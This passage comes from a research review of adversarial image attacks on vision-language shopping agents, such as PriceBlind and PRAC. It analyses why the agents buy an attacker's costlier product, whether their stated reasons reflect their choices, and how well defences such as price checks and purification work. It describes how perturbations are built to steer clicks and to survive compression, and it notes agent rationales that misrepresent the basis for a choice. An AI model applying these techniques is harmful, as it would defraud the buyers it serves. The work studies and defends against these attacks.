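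The pattern also held for a second set of odd pictures, such as a cube-shaped watermelon, but the effects were weaker and there were only 17 to 33 usable examples per model. Both tests covered only cases in which the model gave different answers to the two questions.

### Patching an attacked shop page

Qian and Kang found that PriceBlind's attention shift is largest at layer 20 of 32, which is 63% of the way through the model. This fits Lietzow and colleagues' study, where the decision between the picture and the model's own knowledge formed over a range of layers that began 52% to 76% of the way through. But the match shows only that the shift is largest where models settle such conflicts anyway, not how the attack starts.

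The strawberry experiments may not have covered that start. Lietzow and colleagues intervened only at the last position of the input, where the model produces its answer, and they note that this can underestimate the role of earlier steps such as the processing of picture tokens. PriceBlind's decoupling loss acts on the picture's embedding, before the language model processes anything.

A printed price also differs from a fact the model learned in training. A model that relies on an image of a blue strawberry over its general knowledge may still rely on a readable "$39" over a photograph. *Words or Vision* reported that "blind faith in text" was stronger in open models than in commercial ones. The study compared answers without intervening inside the models, so it can't show which parts of them caused it.

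Activation patching would be fairly simple to apply to PriceBlind because the unaltered and attacked pages differ in only one photograph. An engineer could save the model's internal state at the price tags on the unaltered page and copy it into the attacked run, without changing the photograph's state. If the agent then clicked the $39 machine, the attack must have damaged the model's representation of the prices. If it still clicked the $499 machine, the engineer could restore the original attention weights instead. If the agent then clicked the $39 machine, the result would support Qian and Kang's explanation far more strongly than a table of averages does.

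A negative result would be harder to interpret because models often have several parts that can do the same job, so restoring one may change nothing even though it normally contributes. The patched state also has to fit the rest of the run. If the price tag's saved state contains information about the original photograph, copying it also copies some of that information.

### Heat maps can change while the answer stays the same

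A heat map is easier to produce than a patching experiment, but relying on it alone is risky. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) shows one reason with X-Shift, an attack that makes small changes to a picture to distort the heat map without changing the model's answer.

They tested the attack on CLIP, using heat maps that colour each image patch by how similar its embedding is to a text's embedding. In one example, the picture shows a bench. The attack moves the patch embeddings towards the word "ground", while another part of the loss keeps "bench" as the best label for the whole picture. CLIP still answers "bench", but its heat map highlights parts of the background.

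Babadi and Karimipour conclude that explanations can be "arbitrarily manipulated", which goes further than their results. They measured the overlap between the original and altered maps as the number of patches highlighted in both divided by the number highlighted in either. Across three versions of CLIP and three sets of pictures, the overlap was between 0.45 and 0.87. If both maps highlight the same number of patches, 62% to 93% of the highlighted patches stayed the same.

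It is also unclear which part of the attack changes the map. Removing the main term intended to change it lowered the average overlap with the original map from 0.79 to 0.72. Lower overlap means a larger change, so the attack changed the map more without that term, although the paper's text states the opposite.

A dishonest seller would want to do the reverse of X-Shift, changing the shopping agent's choice while keeping the heat map on the price. Babadi and Karimipour didn't test this. An attacker with full access to the model could add a term to the loss that keeps the map in place, but it is an open question whether the small pixel budget would be enough to do both.

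Even without an attacker, it is difficult to check whether a heat map is right. The usual test hides the regions that the map marks as important and measures whether the model becomes less confident. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) found in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that this test fails when the text and picture contain the same information. For example, if an agent receives prices in both the screenshot and the page code, hiding the price tags in the screenshot has no effect, so a map that correctly highlighted them looks wrong. In their experiments, hiding parts of the picture and hiding parts of the text gave contradictory rankings of the same explanation methods.

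They propose measuring what picture and text contribute together. If *ν* is the model's confidence in its answer with different parts of the input visible, the joint contribution is

*ν*(both) − *ν*(picture only) − *ν*(text only) + *ν*(neither)

Suppose an agent on a two-item page has a confidence of 0.5 in the cheaper machine when it sees neither the price tags nor the request to "buy the cheapest", 0.5 when it sees only one of them, and 0.9 when it sees both. The joint contribution of the price tags and the request is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4. If the prices came twice, as pixels and as page code, and either source were enough for a confidence of 0.9, the joint contribution of the two sources would be 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, which shows that they duplicate each other.

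The best of eight explanation methods by this measure traces an answer back through the model's attention layers. It did better than two methods designed specifically for vision-language models, which tended to highlight conspicuous objects whether or not they mattered for the question. The result supports a limited use of attention, since a method that follows information through the layers can do well where a map of raw attention weights does not.

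### Detecting an error without finding its cause

An engineer may also want to know whether something has gone wrong before the agent places an order. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compared several internal signs of a wrong answer in three open models. One was how sharply the model focused its attention on part of the picture. Another was the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden state (the numbers passed from one layer to the next) to predict whether the answer is right.

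The table gives each measure's AUROC on questions about whether a particular object appears in a picture. AUROC is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1.

| Sign of a right answer | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of the attention map | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
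| Confidence in the answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The models relied on attention, but the shape of the attention map did not indicate whether their answers were correct. Hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11 points in PaliGemma. Hiding any 30% of a picture would probably lower accuracy somewhat, but these patches presumably held much of what the models needed. A model can attend to the right place and still misjudge what is there. In one example, PaliGemma's attention was sharply focused when it was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, but it wrongly answered no.

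The study doesn't refute Qian and Kang's explanation, because it tested how concentrated attention was, not how much of it went to a price. Attention also contained some less obvious information, because a classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.725, though this was still well below the probe's score.

The probe's success at detecting wrong answers doesn't show that the numbers it reads caused them. In LLaVA-1.5, switching off the five units (single numbers in the hidden state) the probe relied on most lowered accuracy on object identification from 100% to 91.7%, while switching off five random units had no effect. In Qwen2-VL, where the probe was most accurate, switching off its top ten units had no effect.

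Mann and colleagues tested the probe on ordinary mistakes, and an adversarial picture might put the model into a state absent from the probe's training data. The probe's advantage also varied with the task. On questions about lettering in pictures, which resemble reading a price tag, PaliGemma's confidence predicted mistakes better than the probe did, at 0.86 compared with 0.81.

### Turning internal activity into text

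A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Newer tools are designed to describe a model's internal state in words. In December 2025, Anthropic presented activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations, the numbers a model computes as it works. An engineer could give such a tool the model's activations from just before the click and ask what the espresso machine costs. An answer of "$39" would suggest that the model had misread the price or matched it to the wrong item, while "$499" would suggest that the error came later.

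Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, using a method called natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. In this method the compressed version is text, and researchers can check how closely the rebuilt activity matches the original. A close match shows that the text contains much of the information in the original activity.

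This is a stricter check than asking whether a description sounds right, but a description could pass it and still mislead a reader. The network that rebuilds the numbers might rely on wording that means nothing to a person. The description also doesn't show whether the state affected the agent's choice. If it described the espresso machine as "a basic plastic appliance", an engineer would still have to change that part of the state and see whether the agent clicked something else.

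## Whether the choice depends on the words, and whether different stories mean different failures

Engineers can test whether an agent's internal state affects its choice by changing the state and seeing what the agent clicks. They can test the agent's written reasons the same way, by changing or removing them. The purchase should change if the reasons help produce the choice, and stay the same if the model made them up to fit a choice it had already made.

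A related question is whether different stated reasons point to different errors, or whether the same error can lead to several stated reasons. Experiments designed for other purposes partly answer both questions.

### Steering the reasons or steering the command

Han and colleagues compared an attack on the rationale with an attack on the command when they tested WebMirage against older methods. One older method, by Wu and colleagues, attacks an agent's captioning model. Two of the agents tested, SeeAct and WebVoyager, have no separate captioning model, so the researchers aimed this attack at the model's rationale instead. They optimized the perturbation to make the rationale name the attacker's item as the best match, and the loss did not include the command.

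This attack drew 14.5% of clicks with SeeAct and 15.6% with WebVoyager. WebMirage, which targets the tokens that determine the command, drew 90.0% and 85.4% on the same tasks. Taken at face value, these results suggest that changing what an agent says has little effect on what it does.

But that conclusion depends on how often the attack changed the rationale, which the paper doesn't report. Let *r* be the share of runs in which the rationale named the attacker's item, and *c* the share of those runs in which the agent then clicked it. The agents never chose this item on the unaltered pages, so if the picture caused few clicks in any other way, for SeeAct

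*r* × *c* ≈ 0.145

The same success rate supports opposite conclusions, depending on how often the attack changed the rationale. If it changed the rationale in every run, *c* is only 14.5%, and the agent mostly acted against its stated reasoning. If it changed the rationale in 15% of runs, *c* is close to 1, and the agent almost always followed its stated reasoning.

The attack may well have failed to change most rationales because long texts are hard to produce on demand. Its reliance on a single screenshot can't explain the 14.5%, because that figure comes from pages arranged as they were during optimisation. Its use of one fixed target rationale may matter more. The only template the paper prints for this attack is an instruction to recommend the item "regardless of the other requirements". If that text was also the target rationale, the attack was optimised to produce something an agent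 would hardly ever write.

When Han and colleagues used WebMirage to target the whole response, including both the reasons and the command, it still got 74.5% of clicks with SeeAct and 63.5% with WebVoyager. Including the reasons in the target therefore weakened the attack but left it effective. The rationale attack lacked both the command and the varied page arrangements, and the results don't show how much each mattered.

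### Agents that write no reasons

A more direct test is to stop the agent from writing reasons. Seip and Hein ran PRAC, the attack on attention, with prompts that asked for a thought and then an action, and with prompts that asked only for an action. They did the same with an attack that makes the model more likely to write a thought recommending the attacker's product. The table shows how often agents selected that product. With unaltered pictures, the rate was about 20% throughout.

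| Model | PRAC, with thoughts (%) | PRAC, action only (%) | Attack on the thought, with thoughts (%) | Attack on the thought, action only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 93.3 | 80.8 | 60.2 | 32.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.5 | 78.1 | 62.4 | 56.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 97.7 | 98.9 | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| EvoCUA | 75.4 | 64.4 | 59.4 | 50.2 |

PRAC clearly doesn't need written reasons to succeed. This is all the more striking because Seip and Hein computed the perturbations using written thoughts.

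The results for GLM-4.6V and EvoCUA are weaker evidence because both models reason in a hidden block before they answer, so the action-only prompt removed only the reasons a user would see. In one printed run with that prompt, EvoCUA compares several pairs of shoes at length and picks one "because it's visually distinct".

Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL don't have such a block, so they are the better test. One of the two action-only prompts also tells the model to reason step by step, which makes the comparison less clear. The other allows only the action as output, and with that prompt PRAC reached 82.3% on Qwen3-VL and 98.9% on Kimi-VL.

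Qwen3-VL's drop of 12.5 points is probably real, since the standard errors of the two rates are 2.0 and 4.1 points. The differences for GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL could easily be due to chance. A difference in scoring may explain a little of Qwen3-VL's drop. An action-only run succeeds only if the click lands on the product, but a run with thoughts can also succeed if the thought names the product.

Another possible reason is that when Qwen3-VL wrote no thoughts, it nearly always clicked the first product on clean pages, which gives PRAC a stronger tendency to overcome. Position explained about 97% of the variation in whether it chose the target, compared with 27% when it wrote thoughts. For Kimi-VL, the figures were 100% and 49%. Writing before acting therefore seems to change how these models choose, although the prompts also differ in other ways. The tendency to click the first product can't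 be the whole explanation, because Kimi-VL had it too and PRAC overcame it almost every time.

The drop is also specific to the version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, which produced the figures above. On the versions with 2 and 4 billion, PRAC did slightly better without thoughts. On the version with 32 billion, its success rate rose from 71.5% with thoughts to 80.3% without them, so writing thoughts may have given that model some protection.

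The attack on the thought depended much more on the words than PRAC did, at least in Qwen3-VL. It raised the selection rate over clean pages by 41 points when the model wrote thoughts and by 12 points when it didn't, while PRAC raised it by 74 and 61 points. The result was similar on the accommodation site, where the listings show prices. Without written thoughts, the selection rate fell from 46.5% to 27.1% under the attack on the thought, but barely changed under PRAC, from 89.2% to 87.8%.

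A natural explanation is that the attack gets Qwen3-VL to write a recommendation, which the model then follows. The change of prompt might also have weakened the attack for other reasons, though PRAC weakened far less under the same change. In Kimi-VL, the attack on the thought worked just as well when the model wrote no thoughts, so its pixels must also affect the choice without going through the words.

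The model's written thoughts may matter more when the attack is weak. Halving PRAC's pixel budget lowered its success rate by 38 points when Qwen3-VL wrote thoughts, and by 50 points, to 36.3%, when it didn't. Perhaps a slight preference for the product leads the model to write something favourable about it, and the text then strengthens the preference.

These results show that an agent can make the choice the attacker wants without writing any reasons, but written reasons may still matter in some cases. The tests provide little evidence about price, because no request included a price limit. A written comparison of $499 with $39 might still prevent some wrong purchases.

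### Why discarded words can still affect the click

The agent's software discards the explanation, but only after the model has finished writing. Reasons that come before the command can therefore still influence it:

P(reasons, command) = P(reasons | page, request) × P(command | page, request, reasons)

WebMirage's loss has the same structure, because it measures the probability of each command token given the earlier text. During optimisation, that text comes from a response the attacker prepared, but in the test the model writes its own. Han and colleagues don't report what the agents wrote before the wrong clicks, so we can't tell whether the text favoured the attacker's item or the agents clicked it despite what they had written.

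An explanation can also affect later steps. In Seip and Hein's tests, the agent's earlier thoughts stayed in its input as it moved from page to page, except for the hidden reasoning of GLM-4.6V and EvoCUA. If an agent writes "I have found the cheapest machine" on the results page, it may be less likely to question the price at the checkout. This could happen even if the sentence came after the click and did not influence it.

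Models vary in how much they rely on their own words. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found that text-only agents moving files followed their written reasoning far more than the facts in the task history. The researchers wrote two versions of each history, one with a file locked and one with it unlocked, then gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other version. With reasoning from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. When the history changed but the reasoning stayed the same, the action changed in at most two pairs.

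Editing only the explicit statements about the lock changed the action in just one pair, so the agents seem to have followed the conclusion and the plan in their reasoning. A shopping agent might likewise click a different product if "so the drip coffee maker is the best choice" were changed, while changing "$499" to "$39" in the middle of its reasoning might have little effect.

Two studies of the same robot-control model, DeepThinkVLA, got different results. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong object, but replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it had written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) edited claims in the reasoning, such as which object to pick up, and found that the robot's movements did not shift detectably in the intended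 direction.

The results may differ because of where the model could find the right goal. In the first experiment, only the reasoning contained it. In the second, the researchers edited only the reasoning, so the robot could presumably still get the goal from its instruction. A shopping agent can find prices both on the page and in whatever it has written about them, and it could follow either.

An agent's stated reasoning can also match its action and still be inaccurate. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) points out that such reasoning can contain statements with little basis in what the model observed. For example, "This is the basic model, so click 17" is consistent with clicking 17, whatever machine 17 looks like.

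Swapping the reasoning on a PriceBlind page would show how much of that attack works through words. Let P(page, reasons) be the rate at which the agent buys the expensive item, with "alt" for the altered page or the reasons written on it, and "orig" for the original. The total effect of the attack splits into two parts:

P(alt, alt) − P(orig, orig) = [P(alt, alt) − P(alt, orig)] + [P(alt, orig) − P(orig, orig)]

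The first bracket is the part that depends on the words, and the second is the part the picture causes even when the words are right. For Mobile-Agent-v2, the total is 82 − 4 = 78 points if the agent writes its reasons before it clicks. Suppose the original reasons cut the success rate on the altered page from 82% to 30%. Then 52 points would depend on the words, and the picture would cause the other 26 even with the right words.

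The swapped text should stop before its conclusion, for example at "The machines cost $499 and $39", so that the model still has to make the choice. If it ended with "so click 21", the model would only have to copy the number.

### Four errors that lead to the same purchase

Suppose an altered photograph has led an agent to buy a $499 espresso machine instead of a $39 coffee maker. At least four errors could be responsible. The model may have misread the price, for example as $4.99. It may have ignored the price. It may have used the price but given the picture more weight. Or it may have matched the coffee maker's $39 price to the espresso machine.

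These errors lead to different predictions if we change the task slightly:

| Error | Agent states the espresso machine's price | Agent also receives the prices as page text | Agent sees the espresso machine alone and states its price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreading | Wrong figure | Buys the coffee maker | Wrong figure |
| Ignoring | $499 | Still buys the espresso machine | $499 |
| Outweighing | $499 | Buys the coffee maker more often | $499 |
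| Misplacing | $39 | Buys the coffee maker, if the text links each price to its product | $499 |

Showing the machine alone separates misreading its price from confusing it with another machine's, because no other price is shown. It is harder to tell whether the agent ignores the price or considers it but gives other factors more weight. Repeating the price in the page text should help more if the agent already gives it some weight, but an agent that ignores prices might also start using them once they appear twice.

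Varying the price gap would be a better test. If the picture outweighs the price, the attack should fail more often when the gap is larger, whereas if the model ignores the price, the size of the gap shouldn't affect the failure rate. E-ShopBench contains a wide range of price gaps, so Qian and Kang could check this in their existing results.

Asking about the price directs the model to the price tag, so it may read "$499" correctly even if it did not use the price when it chose. If the question comes after the purchase, the model may also give a figure that fits what it bought. Asking in a separate run on the same page is therefore safer, but a correct answer then shows only that the model can read the price.

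Qian and Kang's three log patterns correspond fairly well to outweighing, ignoring and misplacing the price. Their tests of page code and prompt wording give some evidence on whether the errors really differ.

### Adding the page code

In a preliminary test, Qian and Kang varied what the agent received and measured how often it chose the expensive item. They tried both the full attack and a version with only the action loss, which pushes the model towards a position on the screen.

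| What the agent receives | Action loss only (%) | Full PriceBlind (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot | 45 | 82 |
| Screenshot and page code | 28 | 52 |
| Page code only | 8 | 13 |

The full attack still succeeded on 52% of pages when the page code gave the model the correct prices. If misreading or misplacing prices caused all the wrong purchases, the code should have prevented nearly all of them. Either the model relied on the screenshot instead of the code, or something went wrong after it had the right figures. The 52% is also close to what random choice would give.

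The drop from 82% to 52% is roughly compatible with the log patterns. If page code prevented only the 25% of failures in which the agent misplaced a price, the success rate would fall to about 62%. If it also prevented the 30% in which the agent didn't mention the price, the rate would fall to about 37%. The observed rate is between the two, but this is a weak test because many other rates would be too.

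A simpler explanation may be that page code weakens the attack in general, for example by giving the model another way to identify what to click. Page code reduced the success rate of the action-loss attack by 38%, although the action loss has no term for price, and that of the full attack by 37%. These percentage reductions give no sign that page code specifically undoes the effect of the decoupling loss, which moves the product's embedding towards those of cheap goods. Measured in odds, however, page code weakened the full attack more than the action-loss attack.

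In the last row, the agent received no picture and so couldn't respond to altered pixels, yet it chose the expensive item on 13% of pages under the full attack and 8% under the partial one. The paper gives no rate for unaltered pages in this setting. These choices may be ordinary mistakes, or some information about the picture may have reached the agent in another form. The five-point difference shows how much the results can vary for reasons unrelated to the picture. With 200 pages in each test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. Qian and Kang warn against treating the difference as evidence of the same visual mechanism.

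Reading the logs from each row would help. If agents that received page code stopped giving the neighbour's price but still called the machine good value, that would be good evidence that the two stories reflect different errors.

### Changing the request

The wording of the request should affect some of the four errors more than others. A model that misreads $499 as $4.99 will probably do so whether the user asks for "the best deal" or sets a strict price limit. But the weight the model gives the price should depend on how clearly the user asks for a low one.

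PriceBlind's success rate varied with the wording, from about 68% under the strict $50 limit to 91% for "budget-friendly" and 95% for "the best deal". This suggests that at least some of the failures happen partly because the agent ignores the price or lets other factors outweigh it. Even 68% is high, because the expensive items cost at least four times the limit.

Qian and Kang don't report how often agents chose the expensive item on unaltered pages under each wording, which is a serious gap in the comparison. An expensive machine can reasonably be "the best deal". If agents chose it 30% of the time without an attack under that wording, and 4% of the time under the strict limit, the attack would have raised the rate by 65 points under the first wording and 64 under the second. The apparent effect of the wording would then almost disappear.

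The strict limit also changes the task, because the agent can check each price against $50 without comparing the two items. The number in the request may also lead it to look for other numbers. The action loss also depends on the request, and the researchers don't say whether they computed new perturbations for each wording. They present the three rates to illustrate a trend and advise against comparing them directly with the main benchmark.

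### Comparing the reasons across different attacks

To learn whether different stories mean different failures, we need failures that we know have different causes. PriceBlind could supply them, because its action loss and its decoupling loss each work on their own. But Qian and Kang didn't compare what agents wrote under each. The closest they come is a remark that with a low weight on the decoupling loss, the agent "more often reads the price and aborts", but that describes failed attacks, and they give no counts.

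If the reasons reflect the error, the decoupling loss alone should produce more descriptions of the machine as basic or plain, and the action loss alone should produce more logs in which the model states both prices correctly and then clicks the wrong item. If the model makes up reasons to fit the purchase, the two sets of logs should look much the same.

Some details in a rationale may be more revealing than its overall verdict. In one run that Seip and Hein print, Qwen3-VL recommends a striped shirt for its tree pattern and its "built-in keyboard", described as useful for typing on the go. They attacked this shirt, among other products, but don't state whether this run used the altered picture. If it did, the description could be a side effect of the altered pixels, since PRAC rewards attention to the picture but doesn't reward any particular description of it. An engineer who read about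 the keyboard would know to check the photograph. Running the same page with the original picture would show whether the model's output still mentions a keyboard.

A comparison of the two losses would have to use pages on which both attacks succeed, so that differences between products don't affect the result. If the successes are independent, that leaves only about 35 of E-ShopBench's 200 pages. Even if researchers used all the successful runs, about 90 for one loss and 78 for the other, they could reliably detect a difference in how often a pattern appears only if it was about 20 percentage points or more. Detecting smaller differences would take several times as many pages.

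Readers could then try to guess from each log, without seeing the picture, which loss had produced it. If they were right half the time, the reasons would give them no usable information about the cause. If they were right 70% of the time, the reasons would help locate the fault even though none mentioned altered pixels. The researchers should also include attacks of different strengths, because weak and strong attacks might lead to different explanations even when they cause the same kind of error.

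## Whether checking the reasons or the price stops the attack

Buyers mainly want a defence to prevent wrong purchases, even if it doesn't identify the error behind them. Researchers have tested defences that question the agent, look up the price separately, try to remove the attack from the image, or check the purchase before it goes through. How well these work depends largely on whether the attacked model has to make the judgement.

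### Asking the agent to think again

Seip and Hein tried two defences against PRAC that change only the agent's prompts. The first is a reflection prompt, a new user message that repeats the agent's choice and asks whether it is truly the best product visible or whether the original assessment was already optimal. They avoided wording such as "Are you sure?", which a model might take as a hint that it was wrong. The second defence adds rules to the agent's instructions that rank the system message above the user's messages, and both above any text in images or on web pages.

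This table shows how often agents chose the attacker's product:

| Model | Unaltered picture (%) | PRAC, no defence (%) | PRAC, ranked instructions (%) | PRAC, reflection prompt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 66.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9 | 82.5 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 93.5 |
| EvoCUA | 21.6 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 62.3 |

Ranking instructions by priority does little because PRAC's image contains no instructions. Reflection helped Qwen3-VL most, but it still chose the attacker's product more than three times as often as on unaltered pages.

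Even Qwen3-VL's improvement is hard to interpret, because Seip and Hein report no test of the reflection prompt on unaltered pages. A model that abandoned its first choice 29% of the time, regardless of what it was, would show the same drop from 93.3% to 66.6%. A user's request to look again helped models in the picture-swap experiments by Shi, Yang and colleagues, but the picture in PRAC is still altered when the model reconsiders.

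The shop also shows no prices, so the model has no fact to check when asked for "the best T-shirt". A prompt asking for each product's price and which is cheapest might work better, but this test doesn't cover it.

### What a reader of the log could catch

Suppose a user sets a $50 limit, and a person or simple program reads the agent's reasons before each order goes through. If the log gives the price as $499, the reader can tell from the log alone that the purchase exceeds the limit. Of the logs that Qian and Kang inspected, 45% stated the high price in this way. The other 55% left out the price or gave a neighbouring product's, so a reader would need to get the true price from another source.

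If *s* is the attack's success rate and *c* is the share of wrong purchases that the reader catches, the rate that remains is

*s* × (1 − *c*) = 82% × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 45%

With 40 randomly chosen logs, the margin of error on the 45% share would put the remaining success rate between about 33% and 57%. If the same shares hold for orders with a limit, the 68% success rate that Qian and Kang measured under a strict $50 limit would fall to about 37%. Both estimates assume that the reader misses no admission.

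When the instruction is "buy the cheapest", reading the log would catch fewer wrong purchases. A stated price of $499 violates the instruction only if something else costs less, so a reader could spot the error only if the log listed both prices and the agent still chose the higher one. Qian and Kang report no such log.

Developers could require the agent to state the price of each item it buys. If every agent that had left out the price gave it correctly, a reader could catch 75% of the wrong purchases made under a limit, and the attack's success rate would fall to about 21%. This estimate is optimistic because a model that has to give a price may give a false one that makes its choice look acceptable.

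A reader who knows the true price doesn't need the log to stop the order, since $499 exceeds $50 whatever reason the agent gives.

### Checking the price outside the model

Qian and Kang propose an arrangement they call Verify-then-Act. They describe it only in outline, but for the two coffee machines it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes a click on the $499 machine, and its software holds the click back.
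2. A separate text-recognition program reads the prices on the page.
3. Ordinary code, with no neural network, compares the price of the proposed item with the order. For "the cheapest", it also needs the other prices.
4. The software carries out the click only if the price satisfies the order.

They tested this and several other defences on Mobile-Agent-v2:

| Defence | Chose the expensive item under PriceBlind (%) | Accuracy on unaltered pages (%) |
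| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82 | 96 |
| JPEG compression | 72 | 94 |
| Blur | 68 | 92 |
| Robust-CLIP (hardened encoder) | 58 | 93 |
| AdPO (hardened model) | 53 | 95 |
| Verify-then-Act | 12 | 88 |
| Verify-then-Act with Robust-CLIP | 9 | 87 |

The price check reduced wrong purchases by about 85%. Adding the hardened encoder lowered the wrong-purchase rate by another three percentage points, but with 200 pages, that difference could be due to chance.

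Comparing the prices outside the model matters because a photograph can't affect code that compares 499 with 39. When the model also received the correct prices as page code, the attack still succeeded about half the time.

The check lowers accuracy on unaltered pages by eight percentage points. Suppose again that one purchase in 100 involves a PriceBlind picture. Among 10,000 purchases, the check would prevent about 70 expensive mistakes and spoil about 790 purchases that would have been right. It would be worthwhile only if an expensive mistake harms the buyer more than 11 times as much as a spoiled purchase. That is plausible if the agent stops and asks when the check spoils a purchase, but less so if it buys something else. Qian and Kang don't report which happened, or why 12% of the attacks still succeeded. The text reader may have misread some prices or matched them to the wrong products.

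#### Orders that a price check can't cover

A program can check a price only against a rule it can apply, such as "under $50", or "the cheapest" if it can read every price. It can't check "budget-friendly" or "the best deal", and PriceBlind succeeded most often with those requests. Even with a $50 limit, a seller can get the agent to choose a $49 machine over an equally good one for $39, and the order passes the check.

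Qian and Kang warn that attackers could respond by targeting the text reader, but they did not test this. Their assumptions make such an attack harder, because the seller controls the photograph but not the price tag. A text reader given only the cropped price tag receives none of the seller's pixels. One given the whole listing is more exposed, since a seller could print "$39" on the photograph. Taking the price from the page code or the checkout total would avoid both problems, and the checkout total also includes shipping.

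### Compression, blur and hardened encoders

Other defences are meant to remove the perturbation or make the model less sensitive to it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and blur averages neighbouring pixels. Robust-CLIP fine-tunes the image encoder on adversarially altered pictures, while AdPO trains the model to prefer the answers it should give without an attack.

PriceBlind's success rate fell to 58% and 53% against the hardened models. On pages with two items, that is close to the 50% expected if an agent picked at random. These defences may therefore have removed much of the bias towards the expensive item without getting the models to compare prices again.

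Qian and Kang suspect that hardening works best against large, arbitrary shifts in a picture's embedding, whereas their decoupling loss moves the embedding towards those of real, cheap products. They could test this by running Robust-CLIP against an attack that uses only the action loss. If their explanation is right, hardening should reduce that attack's success by a larger proportion.

Simple image processing weakens some attacks much more than others. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75 cut PRAC's average success rate from 87% to 22.6%, close to the rate with unaltered pictures. Han and colleagues found that WebMirage, which has twice the pixel budget, still succeeded 75.2% of the time at the same setting. Blur reduced PRAC's success rate to about 25%, but WebMirage's only to 82.5%. Random noise of up to 16/255 halved WebMirage's success rate, to 45.7%, but also lowered the agents'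 accuracy on clean tasks from 100% to 58.5%.

PRAC's perturbations were fragile because Seip and Hein had not optimised them to survive compression. When they included an approximation of JPEG in the optimisation, the average success rate under real compression rose from 22.6% to 41.3%, and on Qwen3-VL it reached 53.3%. Compression is therefore weak protection against a seller who expects it, and many shops already compress uploaded pictures.

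### Purifying the screenshot

A stronger way to clean a picture is diffusion purification, which adds random noise to the picture and then has a neural network remove it. If *x* is the original picture and *ε* is random noise, the noisy version is

*x*_noisy = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*

The number *a* falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. The network is a diffusion model that has learned to turn noisy pictures back into natural-looking ones. Enough noise largely removes the attacker's pattern, but the shape of a coffee machine remains.

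Seip and Hein considered purification too slow for an agent that has to process a new screenshot at every step. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested it on an agent built on Qwen3-VL. Earlier purifiers shrink the whole input to 256 by 256 pixels, which ruins small lettering. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. Lin and colleagues instead cut the input into overlapping tiles of that size. This reduced the loss to 4.0 points when they took a vote over 20 purified copies, and to 10.8 points when they averaged the scores of four copies.

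The simulated shop shows five product cards, each with a photograph, a price and a rating. The agent has to find the kind of product named in the search box, and the attacker alters the photograph of one of the wrong products. The perturbation budget is 64/255, eight times PriceBlind's, so people can see the changes, although two annotators recognised the products as well as they did in the unaltered photographs. Some of the perturbations were optimised to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur.

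The table's last two columns show the share of attacked pages on which the agent still chose correctly. In the first, the attacker knows the agent's model but not the defence. In the second, the attacker also optimises the picture through the defence on the exact page the agent will see.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on unaltered pages (points) | Correct, defence unknown to attacker (%) | Correct, defence known to attacker (%) |
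| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Purifier, same noise everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Purifier with extra noise in one region (DC-4) | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4 with more noise elsewhere too | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

Purification did better than compression with a similar amount of computation. On 273 other attacked pages, with products that Lin and colleagues had not used in development, DC-4 kept 83.2% of choices correct, while the best simple method with similar computation kept 44.0%. A full 200-step version took about 46 seconds to make each purified copy of a page, but DC-4 uses four steps and took about one second on a data-centre chip. The agent combined four copies, so purifying them one after another would add around four seconds per page.

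The accuracy figures for a known defence may still be too high. When Lin and colleagues ran the attack for longer on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 15 points for the purifier with uniform noise and by 2.5 points for DC-4. They report no longer run for the strongest version, so its 80.8% is especially uncertain. On the other hand, a real seller would not know the exact page in advance.

They also reran PRAC in this shop. Ordinary compression and blur kept at least 95% of choices correct against PRAC, but only 28% to 32% against the perturbations designed to withstand such processing. A defence that stops one published attack may therefore fail against a modest improvement to it.

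The purifier doesn't have to find the altered picture. DC-4 adds extra noise in a region it selects using the model's internal activity, but removing this selection made no clear difference. Another method estimates how much noise each part of the page needs. It kept 56.7% of choices correct, while a fixed noise level that did as much harm on clean pages kept 75.0%. The estimate hardly changed on altered photographs because their smooth perturbations resembled ordinary content.

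These results don't show how purification would affect a price comparison. In Lin and colleagues' shop, the agent must recognise a photograph to choose correctly, and accuracy fell to about chance when they blanked it out. The agent therefore needs a clear view of the same part of the page that the attacker alters. With PriceBlind, the seller alters the photograph but the right choice depends on the price tag, so an agent could purify only the photographs and leave the digits sharp. Whether that would stop PriceBlind has not been tested.

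### Checking the purchase before it goes through

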